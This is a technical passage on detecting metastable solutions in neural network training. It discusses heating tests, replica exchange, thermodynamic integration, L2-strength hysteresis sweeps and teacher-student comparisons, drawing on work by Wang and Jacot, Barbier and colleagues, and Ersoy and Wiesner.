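Wang and Jacot ran something close to a heating test on linear networks with three layers of weights and a hidden width of 100. The task was to fill in the missing entry of a 2 × 2 matrix whose diagonal entries are both 1 and whose lower left entry is 0.25. The matrix has rank one if the missing entry is 4 and rank two otherwise.

They trained one network hot, at a learning rate of 0.2 and an L2 strength of 0.1. At various times they copied it and continued training the copy cold, at a learning rate of 0.02 and an L2 strength of 0.001. After about 2,000 hot steps, the network jumped from rank two to rank one. Copies made before the jump filled in the missing entry incorrectly, and copies made after it filled in the correct value, 4. In another experiment, with a lower left entry of 0.2, they alternated between hot and cold periods. All the jumps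 in five runs happened in hot periods, including jumps by networks that had settled during an earlier cold period.

The network's jump from the rank-two solution to the rank-one solution does not show that the first was metastable and the second was the equilibrium. Under Wang and Jacot's loss formula, at the cold L2 strength, a rank-one matrix that fits the known entries has a total loss of about 0.0079. The best rank-two matrix that fits them has a missing entry of about 0.5 and a total loss of about 0.0059. The network therefore jumped to the solution with the higher total loss. The rank-one solution could still have the lower free energy if its basin is broad enough.

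The hot periods also raised the L2 strength a hundredfold, which changed the loss function as well as the noise. At the hot strength, the two matrices above have total losses of 0.79 and 0.59, both higher than the 0.34 for a matrix of zeros. A heating test should therefore keep the L2 strength fixed.

The proof of the one-way rule gives one reason why the hot settings helped. If SGD draws examples from the same column of the matrix many times in a row, the L2 penalty shrinks the weights for the other column almost to zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the streak must last about 1/(learning rate × L2 strength) steps, which is 50 steps at the hot settings and 50,000 at the cold ones. Two of the three known entries share a column, so a streak of 50 has a probability of about (2/3)⁵⁰, or 1.6 in a billion. The network that jumped after 2,000 steps therefore almost certainly jumped by a more likely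 route.

Failing to jump is also weak evidence. With a lower left entry of 0.1, none of the five three-layer networks jumped in about 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did. Zero jumps in five runs is consistent with a jump probability of up to 45% per run.

Wang and Jacot also show that SGD's long-run distribution contains only solutions of rank one or less. If the correct solution has a higher rank, SGD stays there only temporarily, so a metastable solution may be preferable to an equilibrium one. They advise training long enough to lose the excess rank, but not so long that SGD leaves the correct solution.

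### Replica exchange

Replica exchange, also called parallel tempering, combines hot and cold samplers so that the cold one benefits from the hot one's mobility without having to be heated itself. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a ladder of inverse temperatures, from β = 1 down to a value low enough for chains to move freely.
2. Run one chain at each level, sampling from the distribution proportional to exp(−nβL(w)) φ(w).
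3. Every so often, propose that two neighboring chains exchange their parameters.
4. Accept the exchange with the probability given below, and otherwise leave both chains as they are.

For chains i and j, with losses Lᵢ and Lⱼ, the acceptance probability is

min(1, exp[n(βᵢ − βⱼ)(Lᵢ − Lⱼ)])

If the hotter chain has a lower loss than the colder one, the exchange always happens. Otherwise it happens with a probability that keeps every level's distribution correct. After enough exchanges, the fraction of β = 1 samples in each phase estimates that phase's posterior weight, and minus the logarithm of the ratio of two phases' fractions estimates the free energy gap between them.

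The number of levels needed grows with the network's complexity, measured by its LLC, λ. Within a phase, n times the loss fluctuates with a standard deviation of about √λ/β, and its mean shifts by about λΔβ/β² between levels Δβ apart. Exchanges are common only if this shift is no larger than the fluctuations, so Δβ/β can be at most about 1/√λ. With an LLC of 100, neighboring levels can differ by about 10%, and reaching a temperature of 10 takes about 23 levels. An LLC of 10,000 requires about 230 levels, each with its own copy of the network.

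A first-order transition within the ladder's temperature range causes a more serious problem. Exchanges pass solutions between temperatures, but some chain must first cross from A to B. Below the transition temperature, B is the preferred phase but the barrier is high, while above it the barrier is lower but chains rarely visit B. In the earlier example, a chain at equilibrium at a temperature of 3 would spend about one two-millionth of its time in B. At the transition itself, the barrier still makes crossing take about 150 million times as long.

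The two phases also have very different losses there. At a temperature of 1.59, n times the loss averages about 308 in A and 256 in B, with standard deviations of about 4 and 5. Adding levels near the transition makes exchanges between the phases more frequent, but it does not create crossings.

If every chain in the ladder starts in A and none crosses to B, the ladder can still appear to work, because neighboring chains exchange often and the samples at β = 1 agree with each other. Running the whole ladder twice, once with every chain starting in A and once with every chain starting in B, reveals this failure, since the shares of A and B at β = 1 should be the same in both runs. It also helps to count how many times each set of parameters travels from the hottest level to the coldest and back, because neighbors can exchange often without any set completing the trip.

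### Thermodynamic integration

Thermodynamic integration finds a free energy by adding up average losses along a range of temperatures. Let F(β) be minus the logarithm of the total weight at inverse temperature β. Differentiating with respect to β gives the average of nL over that distribution. At β = 0 only the prior remains, and its total weight is 1, so F(0) = 0. Hence

F(1) = ∫ ⟨nL⟩ dβ, from β = 0 to β = 1

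where ⟨nL⟩ is the average at inverse temperature β. In practice, one samples at perhaps 20 values of β and adds up the areas between them.

The average loss jumps at a first-order transition, and a chain that switches late gives the wrong area under the loss curve. In the polygon example with 1,000 examples, suppose a chain starts hot, cools slowly and stays a 5-gon all the way to β = 1. Its average loss is too high from β = 0.601 onward, so it overestimates the total free energy by 7.4 nats. Suppose another chain starts as a 6-gon at β = 1, warms up and becomes a 5-gon only at β = 0.4. Its average loss is too low between 0.601 and 0.4, so it underestimates the total free energy by 3.5 nats. Each curve may look normal by itself, but the 11-nat disagreement shows that at least one of the chains was metastable for part of its run.

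It is usually better to integrate within each phase separately. Choose an inverse temperature β₀ at which chains do cross, and measure the free energy gap there from the shares of A and B. Then follow each phase down to the original temperature without any further crossings:

ΔF(1) = ΔF(β₀) + ∫ (⟨nL⟩ in B − ⟨nL⟩ in A) dβ, from β₀ to 1

For the 5-gon and the 6-gon, we can start the integral at β₀ = 0.601, where they have equal shares and the gap is zero. Within a phase, the average of nL is about n times the minimum loss, plus λ/β. The integral is then −20.55 × 0.399 + 1.5 × log(1/0.601) = −7.4 nats, which matches the direct comparison.

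The two calculations agree because both use the same theoretical losses and LLCs. The method becomes useful when the averages come from sampling, because the measured shares at β₀ include the curvature, the number of symmetric copies and the other constants that the short free energy formula leaves out. The method also needs far fewer samples than counting phases at β = 1, where 5-gons should be very rare.

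Chains must still cross at β₀. If they do not cross at any temperature near the transition, the integral gives only how much the gap changes from one temperature to another, not the gap itself. Chains must also stay in their own phase along the integration path, so samples taken after a chain escapes have to be removed.

### Sweeping the L2 strength up and down

Training settings, such as L2 strength, can be varied in the same way as temperature. If the L2 strength changes slowly enough for the network to stay at equilibrium, the network's state depends only on the current strength, and a sweep up and back retraces the same curve. If the network stays in one phase after another has become preferred, the upward and downward curves separate and form a hysteresis loop.

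A sweep needs a measure that distinguishes the phases, such as the test error or the number of features in use. The sweep starts at a low L2 strength and raises it in small increments, training for the same number of steps at each value. Each network starts from the weights of the previous one. After the feature has disappeared, the sweep lowers the strength again through the same values.

*Geometry of Learning* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2025) reports a partial version of this test, which compares two ways of training at each L2 strength. The networks had two hidden layers of 15 sigmoid units and learned a simple relation between two inputs and one output from 10,000 examples. At each strength, training either continued from the weights found at the previous, slightly lower strength or started from fresh random weights.

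The fresh networks switched from the useful solution to the trivial one, with all weights near zero, at a lower L2 strength than the networks that continued from earlier weights. (One sentence in the appendix states the opposite, but the rest of the discussion supports this reading.) Close to the transition, some fresh networks learned the relation while others at the same strength ended up at the trivial solution. Two phases cannot both be at equilibrium except at the exact crossing point, so at least one group was metastable or had not finished training.

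The experiment swept the setting only upward, so it does not complete a loop. Fresh starts are a reasonable substitute for a downward sweep because they begin closer to zero than a trained network does, but the point where they switch depends on the size of the initial weights. Only a downward sweep shows at what setting a network that has lost the feature learns it again.

Image classifiers provide similar evidence. Ersoy, Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, followed three networks trained on handwritten digits as the L2 strength changed, starting from three different minima. They note that a network typically switches only after the L2 strength has passed the value at which the two minima have equal loss, and that the delay depends on the learning rate, the training algorithm and the initialization. The posterior at a given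 L2 strength depends on none of these, so a switching point that moves with them is a sign of metastability.

### What the loop should look like

The linear network from the trapping experiment is simple enough that we can predict the whole loop from its loss formula. As the L2 strength increases, the network should lose the weaker feature at 0.351, where the minimum with that feature vanishes. The two solutions have equal loss at 0.295. As the L2 strength decreases, the network should keep ignoring the feature well below 0.295. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) point out in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* that in networks this deep, the state without a given feature is a minimum at every L2 strength, so only noise can move the network out of it.

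The barrier to relearning the feature shrinks roughly as the cube of the L2 strength:

| L2 strength | Barrier |
|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.028 |
| 0.2 | 0.0064 |
| 0.1 | 0.0008 |
| 0.03 | 0.00002 |

The downward switch therefore depends on the noise and on how long the sweep stays at each value. Suppose the noise is equally strong in all directions, the temperature is 0.0001, and an escape takes about exp(barrier/temperature) steps. If the sweep stays at each value for 22,000 steps, the network relearns the feature at a strength of about 0.109. Staying ten times longer moves the switch only to about 0.116.

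This slow change helps distinguish a barrier from slow training. Networks that lag behind a moving minimum also produce a loop, but waiting ten times longer at each value makes that lag about ten times smaller, while a loop caused by a barrier barely narrows. A sweep of a linear network with one hidden layer can serve as a further control. Its transition is continuous, so any loop in that sweep comes from training too briefly at each value.

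The midpoint of the loop is a poor estimate of the equilibrium transition. The loop's edges are at L2 strengths of 0.109 and 0.351, so its midpoint is 0.230, but the two states have equal loss at 0.295. At a strength of 0.25, someone using the midpoint would therefore take the state without the feature to be the equilibrium, even though it has the higher loss.

A write-up also has to make the direction of a sweep clear. In the 2026 trapping paper by Ersoy and Wiesner, one appendix describes raising the L2 strength from zero and another describes lowering it. The reported transitions are close to where an upward sweep should lose each feature. A downward sweep should have regained the features only at much lower L2 strengths, so the data probably come from an upward sweep and provide little evidence about what happens when the L2 strength is lowered again.

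### Loops that SGD cannot close

Under SGD, a hysteresis loop may be unrelated to which solution has the lower free energy. Where Wang and Jacot's one-way rule holds, a network that loses a feature as the L2 strength rises would stay at the lower rank permanently, even after the strength is lowered again and even if the higher-rank solution has the lower free energy. With Gaussian noise in every direction, the network could return to the higher rank.

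Repeating the return leg with a little Gaussian noise added to every weight at every step can separate the two explanations. If the feature now returns at a much higher L2 strength, SGD's lack of noise in the unused directions was keeping the loop open. If it still returns late, a barrier is more likely. The extra noise should be too small to change which phase is preferred. One can check this by adding the same noise to networks that still have the feature.

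### Starting from both solutions

Raising the noise and sweeping a setting are both ways to push a network out of its solution. If a rival solution is available, a more direct test is to start one run from the usual random weights and another from the rival, with the same loss, data and noise. If both runs have reached the same equilibrium, their losses and outputs should have the same distribution.

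*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) used this test in a setting where a rival solution is known by construction. A "teacher" network with random weights labels random inputs, with some noise, and a "student" with the same architecture learns from these examples. The student's prior matches the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn, so the teacher is a typical sample from the posterior. The number of examples is α times the square of the input dimension, which keeps it comparable to the number of weights.

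Their theory predicts two main kinds of solution for one hidden layer. In the universal solution, the student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher without matching any of the teacher's hidden units. In the specialized solution, individual student units line up with individual teacher units, and the error is lower. With enough data, the specialized solution has the higher posterior weight.

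Barbier and colleagues sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the family of samplers that includes NUTS. In one experiment, α was 3, the hidden layer was half as wide as the input, and the teacher's output weights took four possible values. When chains started from random weights, the error fell quickly to the value predicted for the universal solution. In large networks, it then leveled off abruptly before falling very slowly toward the value predicted for the specialized solution. The time needed to leave this plateau grew exponentially with the input dimension. Chains that started at the teacher's weights stayed at the specialized solution's value.

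Ordinary training with Adam also stalled at a long plateau, whose duration grew exponentially with the input dimension. These runs used α = 5, an initial learning rate of 0.01 and batches of a quarter of the data. The result depends on the task. For teachers with continuous output weights, the tests were inconclusive about whether the specialized solution is hard to reach.

Networks with two hidden layers had an intermediate metastable state, in which the first layer matched the teacher's but the second did not. At α = 4, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from random weights reached this state, with an error of about 0.2. Only the smallest networks, with 50 inputs, were seen to descend further. Adam stopped earlier, at the universal solution. A run that has left one metastable state may therefore have reached only the next one.

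### Reading a disagreement

If the two starts lead to different results, at least one of the final states is not at equilibrium, but the test doesn't show which. The rival solution may be the metastable one. With too little data, the universal solution has the higher posterior weight, but for some of these amounts of data, chains that Barbier and colleagues started at the teacher stayed in the specialized solution. They could tell which solution was preferred because their theory gives the free energy of each.

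| Random start | Rival start | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | Stays | At least one solution is metastable, so compare free energies |
| Moves to the rival | Stays | The original solution was temporary at this noise level |
| Stays | Moves to the original | The rival was temporary at this noise level |
| Both move to a third state | Both move to a third state | Neither was at equilibrium, so repeat the test with the new state |

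A sampler that has barely moved also produces the first of these results. Barbier and colleagues had to limit some of their three-hidden-layer networks to 30 inputs because chains in larger networks remained stuck at their starting points. So it is worth checking that each chain moves freely within its phase before interpreting its failure to leave.

Two random starts are not a substitute for a random start and a rival start, because both may fall into the same trap.

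A lower error doesn't prove that a network has escaped a metastable state either. With a ReLU teacher of 100 hidden units, a student of the same width trained with Adam reached about twice the error of the universal solution. A student with 500 units reached about 1.2 times that error, still without finding the specialized solution. Barbier and colleagues explain this by supposing that the wide student in effect averages five samples from the same metastable state. Averaging s independent samples should give (s + 1)/s times the error of the full average, which is 2 for one sample and 1.2 for five.

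### Equilibrium checks that a metastable state passes

The teacher-student setting also allows a stricter-looking test. At equilibrium, nothing distinguishes the teacher from another sample from the posterior. The outputs of two independent chains should therefore differ from each other, on average, as much as the outputs of one chain differ from the teacher's:

average (chain 1 − chain 2)² = average (chain 1 − teacher)²

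This is one of the Nishimori identities, equations that follow from Bayes' rule when the student's assumptions about the data are correct. The factor (s + 1)/s also comes from these identities.

Barbier and colleagues assume that these identities also hold inside a metastable state, and their simulations are consistent with this. They tested the equation with 150 inputs, 75 hidden units and 112,500 examples. Two chains started from random weights and settled in the universal solution, while two others started at the teacher and stayed in the specialized one. The ratio of the equation's two sides approached 1 in both solutions.

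A network can therefore pass such a check and still be metastable. The check is still useful earlier, because the equation can fail while a chain is approaching the metastable state. A clear violation suggests that the network has not settled or that the equation's assumptions are wrong.

### When there is no planted solution

Real datasets do not come with a teacher whose weights are known, but one can create a rival in several ways.

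To test whether an architecture and training method tend to get trapped on a given kind of input, one can keep the real inputs, label them with a random network of the same architecture, and train a student from scratch. Barbier and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits reduced to 12 × 12 pixels. The test can't show whether a network trained on the real labels is trapped, because those labels may define a much easier or harder problem.

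One way to find a better solution is to train a second network with extra data, then remove the extra data and continue under the original conditions. For the modular addition networks with modulus 53, one could train on all 2,809 sums and then continue on the original 1,124. If the second network keeps its high accuracy on the removed sums, it provides a long-lived alternative to the memorizing solution. If it gradually loses that accuracy, the general solution is not stable under the original conditions. The extra data would invalidate a measurement of generalization, but here they only supply a starting point.

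Changing a setting gradually can preserve a solution under conditions where training from scratch would not find it. For the regression transformers that stayed with ridge regression on 362 or more tasks, one could start with a network that had memorized 128 tasks and gradually add new ones. If it still memorized its tasks at 362, that would show that a network of this size can memorize that many. One could then compare its training loss and LLC with those of the network trained from scratch.

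Before the comparison, the rival must be trained on exactly the original loss, with the same data, L2 strength and noise. Otherwise, the two runs may differ because their training setups differ. If every constructed rival quickly turns into the original solution, that is evidence for the original, but only against the rivals that someone built.
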